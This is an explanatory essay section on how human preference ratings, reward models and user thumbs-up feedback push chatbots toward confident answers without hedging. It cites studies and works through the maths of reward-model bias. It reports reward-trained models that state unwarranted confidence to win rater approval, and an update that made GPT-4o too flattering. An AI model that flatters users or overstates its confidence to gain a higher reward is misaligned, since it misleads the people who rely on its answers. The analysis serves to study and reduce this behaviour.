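### Raters and users who prefer confidence

Many requests have no answer key, so developers also train chatbots on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This process can favour confident replies at each step.

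*Relying on the Unreliable* (Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined datasets of such comparisons and found that people were biased against replies that express uncertainty. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) varied how assertive replies sounded and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive ones. Reward models seem to learn the same bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of quality.

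Training can make a model almost always give the kind of answer that raters only mildly prefer. In a common kind of reward model, the odds that a rater prefers reply A to reply B are *e* raised to the difference in their scores. If raters choose "1887" over "Probably 1887" 60% of the time, the scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A chatbot that only maximises the score will then always answer "1887", although raters preferred the hedge 40% of the time. Developers usually limit this by penalising departures from the original model. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of answering "1887" by *e*^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of that penalty. With β at 0.1, a model that hedged half the time before training would hedge less than 2% of the time afterwards.

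Leng and colleagues reduced the bias by including stated confidence in the reward model's training, so that it learned to reward high confidence only in good replies. Developers could also show raters the right answer before they choose, at least for questions that have one.

After release, users add to the pressure on models to answer without hedging. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, people were less willing to use a system that hedged in the first person, although it helped them answer more questions correctly. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and someone who often asked it such questions might well switch to o4-mini, which nearly always answers. That person would get slightly more right answers but many more wrong ones, often with no way to tell which were wrong.

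Companies can use users' reactions to train their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the problem partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings could also reward overconfidence, which is a different fault, because a user who rates an answer like "1887" right after reading it usually doesn't know yet whether the year is right.

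Ratings might favour honesty more if users gave them after learning whether the answer was right. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, a wrong answer then lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it (1.42 points against 0.45). That ratio is close to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues' formula sets for a 75% threshold. If trust in a chatbot rose and fell at those rates, the chatbot would need to be right about 76% of the time to avoid losing trust overall, and answering "1887" without a caveat would lose slightly more trust than it gained on average.
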